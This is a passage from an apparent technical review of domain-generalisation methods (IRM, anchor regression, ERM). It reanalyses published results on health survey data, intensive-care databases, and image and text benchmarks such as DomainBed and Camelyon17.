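| Neural network | 83.64 | 69.70 | 73.84 | 73.29 |
| Group DRO | 78.40 | 69.61 | 73.49 | 72.28 |
| IRM | 71.17 | 61.21 | 62.96 | 64.89 |
| VREx | 59.74 | 56.62 | 63.53 | 63.06 |

Every method did better out of distribution with all inputs than with only the causal ones, by 3.7 percentage points for IRM and 7.1 for XGBoost. But the neural network, Group DRO and VREx did 0.5 to 1.2 points better with the arguably causal inputs than with all inputs.

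These figures average five random hyperparameter settings per method and data set, without tuning. That is a poor test of IRM, whose results depend heavily on the penalty weight $\lambda$. (The paper is also unclear about the number of data sets. Its text describes an average over the six with more than one training domain, while a caption refers to eight.)

The comparison with XGBoost also mixes the effect of the IRM penalty with the difference between trees and neural networks. The ordinary neural network is a fairer baseline. IRM was less accurate than that network by 8.4 points out of distribution and 12.5 points in distribution.

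In an appendix, Reddy and colleagues tuned the neural network, Group DRO and IRM. They tried 100 settings for each method on each of five data sets, chose the best by accuracy on validation data from the training domains, and then trained with five random seeds. XGBoost was not part of this comparison. The out-of-distribution accuracies were as follows, with IRM's standard deviation over the seeds in brackets:

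| Data set | Neural network | Group DRO | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital readmission | 61.75 | 57.60 | 50.85 (1.74) |
| Food stamps | 82.00 | 81.41 | 78.01 (0.00) |
| Diabetes | 83.22 | 82.90 | 43.48 (31.9) |
| Income | 81.46 | 80.16 | 60.20 (0.00) |
| Unemployment | 96.04 | 96.10 | 94.84 (0.00) |
| Average | 80.89 | 79.64 | 65.48 |

The in-distribution averages were 83.67 for the neural network, 82.48 for Group DRO and 67.65 for IRM. Reddy and colleagues repeated both the tuned and untuned figures in their 2026 conference slides.

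The neural network's average out-of-distribution accuracy is 73.29 without tuning and 80.89 with it, but most of that increase probably comes from leaving out a data set. According to the text, the untuned average covers six data sets, including public health coverage, which the tuned comparison omits. If tuning had changed nothing on the other five, the two averages would imply an accuracy of about 35% on public health coverage. That is plausible, because by the researchers' estimates this data set has the largest difference in outcome rates between domains.

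IRM's training seems to have failed in the tuned runs. On three data sets its accuracy was identical for all five seeds, as would happen if the network gave everyone the same answer. On diabetes, the results are consistent with two runs predicting "no diabetes" for everyone and three predicting "diabetes" for everyone. With diabetes rates of 12.7% in distribution and 17.4% out of distribution, this pattern would give average accuracies of 42.54 and 43.48, with standard deviations of 36.5 and 31.9, which match the reported values.

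A large penalty could cause such a collapse. IRMv1's gradient is close to zero when the network outputs values near zero for every case, and tiny differences then decide which answer everyone receives. Always predicting "no diabetes" would have been about 83% accurate in the new domain, which alone would have closed half of the gap between IRM's average and the neural network's.

The 15-point gap in the tuned comparison therefore doesn't tell us how much accuracy is lost by enforcing invariance. The study by Nastl and Hardt is better evidence because IRM was roughly as accurate there as models trained on plausible causes, though it offered no advantage over them.

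### Estimates of concept shift near 2

Reddy and colleagues also estimated how much the domains differ, and took the results as a sign that the confounder's distribution had shifted. For seven of their eight data sets, the estimated concept shift $I(Y;E\mid X)$ is between 1.88 and 2.13. These values exceed the limit whether they are in bits (limit 1) or nats (limit 0.69), so the impossible estimate for hospital readmission, discussed earlier, is not an isolated case.

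The other estimates in the same table allow a check, because the chain-rule equations given earlier imply that the concept shift equals $I(Y;E)+I(X;E\mid Y)-I(X;E)$:

| Data set | Reported concept shift | Implied by the other estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital readmission | 2.03 | 0.08 |
| Food stamps | 2.12 | 0.05 |
| Income | 2.06 | 0.10 |
| Public health coverage | 1.95 | 0.42 |
| Unemployment | 2.01 | 0.02 |
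| Diabetes | 2.13 | 0.06 |
| Hypertension | 1.88 | 0.24 |
| ASSISTments | 0.37 | 0.25 |

None of the implied values exceeds the limit, though their accuracy depends on the estimates used to calculate them. The ranking also changes, since Diabetes has the largest reported concept shift but one of the smallest implied ones.

The error may come from the estimator, which uses the distances between neighbouring data points. It was originally designed for continuous variables, whereas the outcome and the domain take only a few values. The problem seems to affect mainly estimates on raw inputs. For the features that trained models extract, Reddy and colleagues report concept shifts of about the same size as the label shifts, which is consistent with the chain rule.

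They computed each estimate on ten random subsets of the data and found that all the estimates differed significantly from zero. This test cannot detect a bias that is the same in every subset.

Even accurate estimates would not establish hidden confounding, because concept shift also arises when domains define the outcome differently, as with the looser pneumonia labels at Mount Sinai. Food stamps are another likely example, since each state has its own eligibility rules. Two households in different states with identical circumstances could therefore have different outcomes, even if the data contained every relevant fact about them.

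### Anchor regression in nine intensive-care databases

Hospital records provide a more favourable test of partial invariance. In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2026) combined nine intensive-care databases from Europe, the United States and China, with about 400,000 patients and 10 million observations. They describe their study as the largest application of anchor regression so far.

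The motivating example has the same structure as the confounding problem. Vasopressors raise blood pressure, and this effect should be the same in every hospital. Doctors give these drugs to severely ill patients, so their use is also associated with a higher risk of death. That association can change with each hospital's treatment policy.

The study has four prediction tasks:

- circulatory failure within 8 hours
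- acute kidney injury within 48 hours
- the logarithm of blood lactate in 4 hours
- the logarithm of creatinine, a marker of kidney function, in 24 hours

Each model received between 100 and 200 inputs, which summarised a patient's recent measurements and treatments.

Londschien and colleagues treated each database as a domain. They used anchor regression, which penalises differences in mean error between domains with strength $\gamma$, and extended it to boosted decision trees. Anchor regression's theoretical guarantee does not cover the trees, but trees predict a constant value outside the range of the training data, so their predictions can't become extreme when a new hospital's patients are unusual.

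The researchers used six of the databases for training. When one of the six was the target, they trained on the other five. They set aside the remaining three for testing because they expected these to differ most. NWICU comes from hospitals around Chicago and has sparser records, Zigong covers only patients with suspected infections, and PICdb comes from a Chinese children's hospital.

The table shows how much anchor regularisation reduced the mean squared error in predicting creatinine, compared with the same model at $\gamma=1$. A dash means the paper's text describes no clear gain.

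| Target | Country | Patients | Boosted trees | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | United States | 188,257 | about 1% | small |
| MIMIC-IV | United States | 65,204 | – | – |
| HiRID | Switzerland | 33,586 | about 1% | – |
| MIMIC-III | United States | 27,337 | about 1% | small |
| SICdb | Austria | 21,403 | – | 1–3% |
| AUMCdb | Netherlands | 19,993 | – | – |
| NWICU | United States | 22,969 | about 1% | – |
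| PICdb | China | 12,565 | about 3% | 1–3% |
| Zigong | China | 2,583 | – | 1–3% |

The other tasks showed a similar pattern, with gains for some targets, often including those the researchers had set aside as unusual. For acute kidney injury, the area under the precision-recall curve, a common measure for rare events, improved by about 1% for some targets and about 4% for PICdb.

One would expect a penalty on mean errors to help on a target like PICdb. Its average log creatinine is −0.38, compared with between 0.12 and 0.27 in the six training databases, so its patients are far outside the usual range of the training data.

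The gains depend on choosing $\gamma$ well. To choose it without target data, Londschien and colleagues held out each training database in turn and picked the value with the lowest average error. This usually gave a $\gamma$ between 1 and 4, which they consider reasonable for the six similar databases but too small for the three unusual ones. A hospital without labelled data might therefore not achieve the largest gains in the table.

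Knowing the size of the shift in advance is not enough to choose $\gamma$ either, because the best $\gamma$ also depended on the ordinary penalty that linear models usually place on large coefficients. When the researchers made that penalty ten times stronger, the best $\gamma$ fell to about a tenth of its previous value. They know of no explanation for this relationship.

The choice of anchor mattered less than the theory suggests. An anchor should come from outside the system, which rules out diagnosis codes because staff assign them at the end of a patient's stay. Using these codes as anchors still improved predictions for some targets.

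### Measuring the gains in patients

A 1% reduction in error is hard to interpret, particularly since some databases are harder to predict than others. Londschien and colleagues therefore asked how many target patients a model trained only on local data would need to match the external model. They drew random samples of 25, 35, 50 and more patients from the target data, repeated this 20 times, and found the sample size at which the median local model matched the external one.

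On this scale, gains that had looked minor were substantial. For creatinine in MIMIC-III, matching the best anchor-regularised trees took about twice as many local patients as matching the trees without the penalty. The same was true of the linear models for eICU, SICdb and Zigong.

PICdb, by contrast, had the largest reduction in error, but fewer than 100 local patients were enough to match any of the external models for creatinine, and the penalty raised that number relatively little. Londschien and colleagues conclude that anchor regularisation helps most in the most unusual domains. That is true of the error at PICdb, but less so of the increase in the number of local patients needed to match the external models.

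### Three regimes of target data

Once some labelled target patients are available, the hospital can refit the external model. For linear models, Londschien and colleagues fitted the target data with a penalty on the distance from the external coefficients. For trees, they kept the splits that sort patients into groups and replaced each group's prediction with a weighted average of the old value and one estimated from the target patients. A group without target patients keeps its old value. They chose the weights and $\gamma$ by cross-validation on the target patients.

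They then compared this refitted model with the unchanged external model and with a model trained only on target data. As the number of target patients grows, the best choice changes twice:

1. With very few patients, the external model is best without any changes.
2. With more patients, refitting the external model is best.
3. With many patients, a purely local model is best and the external data add nothing.

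For five of the six training databases (all except SICdb), a purely local model needed about 1,500 to 15,000 target patients to match the unchanged external model, with the exact number depending on the target and the task. Refitting overtook the external model with fewer patients, since it was the best of the three approaches at intermediate sample sizes. The external data stopped being useful at about 10,000 to 50,000 target patients.

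External data were less useful for the unusual databases and SICdb. At PICdb, they were only as useful as data from about 100 local patients for predicting lactate or creatinine. A children's hospital would therefore soon do better with its own records than with a model trained on hundreds of thousands of mostly adult patients, even one with the best anchor penalty.

The upper limits are rougher than the lower ones because the researchers extended the fitted curves beyond the data when a database had too few patients to reach a transition. For example, no database has much more than 30,000 patients for circulatory failure, so any transition near 50,000 is an extrapolation.

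These numbers are consistent with Yang and colleagues' COVID-19 screening results at the larger hospital trusts. A hospital with only a few hundred labelled patients should therefore not train a model on their data alone, unless its patients are very unusual.

The comparison does not separate out the benefit of invariance after refitting, because cross-validation could choose $\gamma=1$, which gives an ordinary external model. A curve for the best refitted model does not show how often a larger $\gamma$ would have helped.

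### Earlier intensive-care results and larger external data sets

Londschien and colleagues call their result a rare success for intensive-care data. They cite two examples of mixed or negative results. In work by Rockenschaub and colleagues, many other methods for unseen domains gave little benefit over simple baselines. The second example is a 2022 study by Guo, Pfohl and colleagues of changes in clinical data over time.

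The new results conflict with that work less than they may seem to. Error typically fell by 1% to 3%, but not for every target, and the improvement depended on the parameter $\gamma$, which is hard to choose. A benchmark that averaged over the targets and selected $\gamma$ on the training databases might well have reported little difference.

Training an external model on more data can also improve it. Burger and colleagues (2025) built a large pretrained model for intensive care. Londschien and colleagues report that this work found a square-root rule, in which quadrupling the external data improved predictions at a new hospital about as much as doubling the local data would. Matching the model's predictions at a new hospital would take training data from several thousand local patients, similar to the numbers for anchor-regularised trees.

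If the same rule applied to the trees and linear models, doubling the number of local patients needed to match an external model would take four times as many external patients, or about 1.6 million instead of 400,000. For the few targets where anchor regularisation doubled that number, a well-chosen penalty would have had the same effect without any new records. A hospital whose external model performs as well as one trained on 5,000 local patients could instead label 5,000 more of its own patients, whose outcomes are often already in its records.

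## Measurements on image and text benchmarks

Researchers test invariance on images and text by training models with different methods and comparing their accuracy on a domain held out of training. They use this comparison because nobody can sort the pixels of a photograph into causes and effects the way Nastl and Hardt sorted survey answers.

### DomainBed

By 2020, researchers had published more than thirty methods for generalising to unseen domains, but they had tested them with different networks, data sets and ways of choosing hyperparameters. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to compare ERM, IRM and seven other methods under the same conditions.

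DomainBed contains seven image data sets. Coloured MNIST and Rotated MNIST are artificial. The domains in Rotated MNIST are different rotation angles of the digits. In PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet, the domains are styles of picture, such as photographs and sketches. VLCS combines four collections of photographs, and Terra Incognita contains pictures of wild animals from cameras at different locations.

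Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hid each domain in turn and trained on the others. Every method got 20 random settings per hidden domain. They then repeated the whole study twice more with new settings, starting weights and data splits, for a total of 45,900 networks. To choose among the 20 models, they compared three rules:

- *Training-domain validation* takes the model with the highest accuracy on held-back examples from the training domains. It assumes that the hidden domain resembles them.
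- *Leave-one-domain-out validation* also leaves out each training domain in turn, and takes the settings with the highest average accuracy on the domains left out.
- *Oracle selection* uses labelled examples from the hidden domain. Each method could check each of its 20 settings once, at the end of training.

The table gives the average accuracy on hidden domains in per cent.

| Data set | ERM, training-domain validation | IRM, training-domain validation | ERM, oracle | IRM, oracle |
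|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 52.0 | 51.8 | 58.5 | 70.2 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 97.9 | 98.1 | 97.9 |
| VLCS | 77.4 | 78.1 | 77.8 | 77.1 |
| PACS | 85.7 | 84.4 | 87.1 | 84.6 |
| Office-Home | 67.5 | 66.6 | 67.1 | 67.2 |
| Terra Incognita | 47.2 | 47.9 | 52.7 | 50.9 |
| DomainNet | 41.2 | 35.7 | 41.6 | 36.0 |
| Average | 67.0 | 66.0 | 68.9 | 69.2 |

With leave-one-domain-out validation, ERM averaged 63.8 and IRM averaged 62.9. Under each of the three rules, no method averaged more than one point above ERM.

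Under each selection method, one data set accounts for most of the difference between ERM and IRM. Under training-domain validation, ERM would average 71.3% and IRM 71.1% without DomainNet. Under oracle selection, IRM has the higher average only because of Coloured MNIST. On the other six data sets, ERM averages about 71% and IRM about 69%.

The jump for Coloured MNIST shows how a selection rule can make a method fail. When the held-out domain is the one where the correlation between colour and label reverses, colour predicts the label better than shape does on the validation data. Training-domain validation therefore selects a model that uses colour, even if one of the 20 IRM runs learned the invariant predictor.

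ERM also beat the best published results on four of the data sets by 0.8 to 2.0 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to a larger network, careful tuning and strong data augmentation (random changes to the training images). They describe augmentation as a way of removing features. For example, turning some images grey makes a model less dependent on colour. The ERM models for the photographs and drawings therefore already had some invariance, which the researchers had chosen by hand.

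They doubted that all of these data sets were realistic. They pointed out that someone who wanted to classify cartoons would find it easiest to collect a small labelled set of them, which is the starting point of target fine-tuning. They also thought that, except in Coloured MNIST, the domain probably has little effect on how images relate to labels. If so, there are few misleading relationships for ERM to learn, and IRM can improve little on it.

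### Batch size and the variety of test domains

Even on Coloured MNIST, the measured benefit of IRM depends on training details. Arjovsky and colleagues used all 50,000 training images for every update. In *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested IRMv1 and six variants of it with random batches of 1,024 images, because the added randomness can help training escape poor solutions.

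All seven methods improved. IRMv1 rose from 67.1% to 68.3%, and the gap between the best and worst methods shrank from 2.5 points to 1.1, so much of the apparent difference between variants had come from the batch size. All seven remained more than 4 points below a model trained on greyscale images, which scored 73.4%.

These scores are averages over 19 test domains, in which the colour is wrong for between 5% and 95% of images, in steps of 5%. Earlier studies had mostly used a single test domain, with the colour wrong for 90% of images. A variant called IRM Game did better than IRMv1 in that domain, but worse when the colour was wrong for fewer than 40% of images.

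A plain average over the 19 domains suits a developer who thinks that colour is as likely to mislead as to help. Colour's error rates across the domains are symmetric around 50%, so a predictor that follows colour alone averages exactly 50% accuracy; ERM averaged 49.2%. But following colour would be more accurate than IRMv1 in about six domains, those where colour is wrong in at most 30% of cases.

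Zhang and colleagues ran the same comparison on other data sets. "ERM's range" is the difference between ERM's accuracy in its best and worst test domains.

| Data set | Unstable feature | ERM | IRMv1 | ERM's range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured objects | Colour | 41.1% | 64.4% | 86.4 |
| CIFAR-MNIST | Digit added to a photograph | 40.4% | 61.5% | 85.5 |
| CelebA (smiling or not) | Hair colour | 72.4% | 72.5% | 10.7 |
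| VLCS | Surroundings | 63.2% | 62.7% | 12.4 |
| PACS | Texture | 70.0% | 68.9% | 14.3 |

IRMv1 gained more than 20 points on the two data sets where a change in the unstable feature made ERM's accuracy collapse, but nothing on the three where ERM's accuracy was fairly steady. Zhang and colleagues' variant, BLOC-IRM, had the highest average on all five, but its lead over ERM on VLCS and PACS was less than 0.4 points, about the size of the variation between runs.

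Nearly all the IRM methods lost accuracy on Coloured MNIST when the network's layers were wider than the usual 390 units. Results from small networks are therefore a poor guide to how IRM would behave with today's much larger models.

### Penalty strength

Yoshida and Naganuma (2024), in *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration*, varied IRMv1's penalty weight $\lambda$ between 1 and 10,000. Besides accuracy, they measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Calibration is relevant to IRM because a model that is perfectly calibrated in every domain is also invariant, in the sense that its 80% predictions are right 80% of the time in each domain.

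A larger $\lambda$ improved calibration in the test domain on both Rotated MNIST and Coloured MNIST, but it sharply reduced accuracy on Rotated MNIST. On Coloured MNIST, IRMv1 and two of its variants had become more accurate mainly by predicting probabilities near 50%. Low calibration error doesn't prove that a model has learned anything useful, because a model that always answers 50% is perfectly calibrated and perfectly invariant if both classes are equally common in every domain.

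They also plotted in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, without giving exact numbers. On Coloured MNIST, the two accuracies of IRMv1 moved in opposite directions during training, with one about as far above 50% as the other was below it. Across methods, too, models with higher accuracy in the test domain had lower accuracy in the training domains.

Yoshida and Naganuma infer from this trade-off that the IRM methods had not learned invariant features. The trade-off alone doesn't show that, because even a model that switched completely from using colour to using shape would lose accuracy in the training domains and gain it in the test domain. The symmetry around 50% is better evidence, because a model that predicts from shape is right more than half the time in both the training and test domains.

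On Rotated MNIST, PACS and VLCS, the two accuracies rose together. IRMv1 averaged 79.1% in the test domains and ERM 78.3%, a difference well within the variation between runs. However, the researchers stopped training each model at a fixed validation accuracy to compare calibration fairly, which also makes the models' accuracies more similar. Calibration error was 9.7 points for IRMv1 and 9.9 for ERM. It was lowest, at 7.4, for a variant that also penalises the variance of the features.

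### Whether the two accuracies rise together

Several large studies seemed to support the idea that in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy always rise together, in which case a developer could maximise the first and ignore invariance. Miller and colleagues (2021) rescaled the accuracies of many image models and found an almost linear relationship between the two. Wenzel and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned pretrained networks on many data sets and found that the relationship was sometimes flat or unclear, but never inverse.

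In 2023, Teney, Lin and colleagues challenged this conclusion in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. Their main evidence comes from Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from different hospitals. It is part of WILDS, a benchmark that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues released in 2021. WILDS covers shifts that occur in practice, such as a new hospital or, in the satellite images of FMoW, a new region. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had asked for tests of this kind.

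Teney and colleagues started from ten networks that the WILDS team had trained on Camelyon17 with different random seeds. They froze each network's features and retrained the last layer for one to ten passes through the data, using ten seeds for each number of passes, which gave 1,000 ERM models. To cover a wider range of behaviour, they also trained last layers in groups of 24, with a penalty that made the layers in each group rely on different features.

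For nearly all ten networks, longer training slightly raised in-distribution accuracy and lowered out-of-distribution accuracy. Among the more varied models, both rose together up to a point, beyond which further in-distribution gains came with out-of-distribution losses.

This pattern disappeared when the researchers imitated earlier studies by keeping only the models trained for ten passes and plotting all ten networks on one graph. In-distribution accuracy was then nearly constant, while out-of-distribution accuracy varied widely. Differences between the networks hid the trade-off within each one.

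Models built on one of the networks had out-of-distribution accuracy of roughly 45% to 70%, while models built on another had roughly 65% to 90%, although the networks had similar in-distribution accuracy. On Camelyon17, a lead of a few points for IRM or ERM is therefore weak evidence that the method is better, unless the lead holds over many seeds.

Teney and colleagues found inverse relationships on four of five further data sets. One is a text benchmark in which a small language model assigns research abstracts to 172 subject categories, with training and test abstracts from different periods. ERM and several simple alternatives all showed the trade-off, both when methods were compared and during the training of a single model. Another is Waterbirds, where the backgrounds are artificial. Teney and colleagues also found the inverse pattern on three benchmarks in published results on whether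 one sentence follows from another.

They therefore object to training-domain validation, which discards any model that has lost some in-distribution accuracy. DomainBed's oracle results give a rough estimate of the accuracy missed this way. Oracle selection raised ERM's accuracy by 6.5 points on Coloured MNIST, 5.5 on Terra Incognita and 1.4 on PACS, but by less than half a point on each of the other four data sets. These figures may understate the loss, since DomainBed trained every model for a fixed number of steps and so its results exclude any benefit from stopping early.

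Teney and colleagues did not train with IRM, so the inverse relationships they found don't show that it would have helped. They also needed labels from the test hospital to find their best out-of-distribution models, and a developer with those labels could also fine-tune. Methods that use extra knowledge of the task have exceeded both the best in-distribution and the best out-of-distribution accuracy in the Camelyon17 experiment, so the trade-off is not a fixed limit. Teney and colleagues say it is difficult to estimate how common inverse relationships are.

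### Shifts that leave unstable features useful

Salaudeen and colleagues argued in 2025 that many benchmarks favour ERM because their shifts leave its unstable features useful. The worked example shows how the choice of test domain can produce either side's findings. Take the predictor $X+bZ$, where $Z$ is the proxy for the hidden cause, and raise $b$ from 0, the invariant predictor, to 0.35, the ERM solution for the training domains $a=1$, $2$ and $3$:

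| Coefficient $b$ | Average training error | Test error, $a=1.5$ | Test error, $a=5$ | Test error, $a=-2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.26 | 1.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.04 | 2.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 2.65 |
| 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 3.03 |

At $a=1.5$, training and test performance improve together throughout, as in the studies by Miller and Wenzel. At $a=5$, they improve together at first and then diverge, as on Camelyon17. At $a=-2$, every improvement in training performance increases the test error.

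A benchmark made up of domains like $a=1.5$ would rank ERM above even a perfect invariant predictor, so it could not test whether a method had found invariant features. It could still be a good guide to which model to use if the shifts that occur in practice are also of this kind. A benchmark like Coloured MNIST is less useful for choosing a model, because it shows that IRM can help after a reversal but not how often reversals happen.

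### Differences between the training domains

Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, look for the reason for ERM's success in the training data. They claim that ERM comes closer to an invariant predictor when the training domains differ more from one another. In their main experiment they changed one of the two training domains of Coloured MNIST, so that colour was wrong for 50% of its images instead of 20%:

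| Colour wrong in training | ERM, colour wrong in 10% | ERM, colour wrong in 90% | IRM, colour wrong in 10% | IRM, colour wrong in 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 83.6% | 28.3% | 85.2% | 15.2% |
| 10% and 50% | 76.3% | 49.5% | 63.8% | 57.4% |

Both methods became much more accurate in the reversed domain and less accurate where colour was reliable.

For ERM, the cause is the drop in colour's average reliability from 85% to 70%, which made shape, at 75%, the better clue. ERM pools its data, and an equal mixture of images with colour wrong in 10% and in 50% of cases has the same distribution as two identical domains with colour wrong in 30%, so ERM would learn the same thing with no shift between the domains. IRM does use the domain labels, so it may have gained from the larger difference between domains as well as from the weaker colour signal.

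Their regression experiment has the same problem. The unstable input is the outcome plus noise, and they compare three domains with noise variances of 1 to 3 against thirty domains with variances of 1 to 30. ERM's weight on the unstable input is $1/(1+\bar v)$, where $\bar v$ is the average variance. The weight falls from 0.33 with three domains to 0.06 with thirty, but thirty identical domains with a variance of 15.5 would also give 0.06.

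Zheng and Teng support their claim with a theorem that can't be right as stated. Under the theorem, an estimate is close to the correct predictor in nearly all domains if there are enough of them and they differ sufficiently. But the theorem applies to any estimate, even one that gets every case wrong. All of their experiments use synthetic data.

In another theoretical paper, *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion about ERM. They argue that it is insufficient when the frequency of the classes and their appearance both change. They show that the error in a new domain is at most the sum of three terms: the training error, a term for the change in class frequencies, and a term for the change in the network's representation of each class. ERM directly reduces only the training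 error.

An upper bound of this kind doesn't show that ERM does badly, since the other two terms may be small. Yeom and colleagues also use the bound to justify a training penalty that pulls together images of the same class from different domains. They prove that the distance in the appearance term is no larger than the penalty plus two other quantities, one of which is the diameter of the feature space. Since that distance can never exceed the diameter, the inequality holds whatever the penalty is and gives no reason to reduce it.

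### Stable features in biomedical images

A developer can also achieve invariance by taking stable features from a large pretrained model instead of learning them with IRM. *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* tests this with anatomix, a network trained on synthetic three-dimensional images so that its features change little between scanners and imaging methods. The task is to outline organs, vessels or tumours in a scan.

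The study's method, MaskGen, feeds a network both the raw scan and the frozen anatomix features. During training it hides a random selection of these inputs so the network can't rely on the raw scan alone. The table compares MaskGen with ERM on raw scans and with anatomix fully fine-tuned on the training domain. Scores measure the overlap between the predicted and true outlines, from 0 to 100.

| Structures | Shift from training to test | ERM | Fine-tuned anatomix | MaskGen |
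|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal organs | CT to MRI | 57.4 | 56.8 | 67.5 |
| Brain tumours | Type of MRI image | 38.9 | 37.7 | 46.2 |
| Brain vessels | CT to MR angiography | 24.6 | 17.3 | 47.8 |
| Heart | Mild or moderate to severe disease | 63.6 | 64.6 | 65.8 |
| Abdomen | Phase of the MRI scan | 25.3 | 23.7 | 46.0 |
| Prostate | Hospital | 83.0 | 84.2 | 84.7 |

On validation data, a network that received only the stable anatomix features scored 0.5 to 5.9 points below the best version of MaskGen. Adding the raw scan without hiding any inputs lowered the network's score on three of the six data sets. The unstable information in the scan helped reliably only when training limited how much the network depended on it.

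The study also offers a proof that invariance limits performance. If the raw scan carries information about the outline beyond what the stable features provide, the best predictor using both has a lower error in every domain than the best predictor using only stable features. This is correct, but the best predictor using both can differ between domains. The study's further conclusion that adding the unstable input improves performance in any given domain therefore doesn't follow for a single model trained on the source. In the worked example at $a=-2$, the proxy helps a model fitted there but harms the ERM model trained elsewhere.

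Fine-tuning anatomix on the training domain removed most of its advantage. The fine-tuned network scored within 2 points of ordinary ERM on five data sets and 7 points below it on brain vessels. Tuning only the second half of the network, which turns internal features into an output, gave similar scores. MaskGen's lead over both versions is within the margin of error on the heart and prostate data. MaskGen's main network is also about six times as large as anatomix, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing the features.

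The researchers used source fine-tuning. For abdominal organs, they tuned the network on CT scans and tested it on MRI, whereas target fine-tuning would have used labelled MRI scans.

The study includes methods that adapt to unlabelled target scans. One of them, Stable Feature Boosting, uses predictions from stable features as rough labels. It scored higher than MaskGen on the prostate data, 85.4 against 84.7, and lower on the other five. IRM is not among the baselines, because the main comparison covers only methods that work without domain labels, which medical data sets often lack.

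### IRM and target fine-tuning on the same benchmark

None of these image and text studies runs both IRM and target fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned on target labels from Camelyon17 but didn't include IRM. On text, Yu and colleagues compared Causal Fine-Tuning with other methods that use no target labels. Ha and Chen ran both approaches on the same data, but only on simulations and laboratory measurements.

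On DomainBed, the average accuracy of ERM and IRM differed by about one point. Rosenfeld and colleagues refitted the last layer using labels from the test domain and gained 10 to 15 points over the best methods for unseen domains. This is a rough comparison, but labels from the test domain probably matter far more on such data than the choice of training method.

Recent work also has not established how IRM compares with ERM when both start from a current pretrained model. The DomainBed results come from ResNet-50, and Zhang and colleagues used the smaller ResNet-18. Of the 2026 studies, Zheng and Teng's covers only synthetic data, and the biomedical one does not include IRM.

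An experiment could close both gaps by training one current model with ERM and with IRM on the same domains, then fine-tuning each version on 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 target labels. Those totals would have to include any labels used to choose the penalty weight or decide when to stop training.
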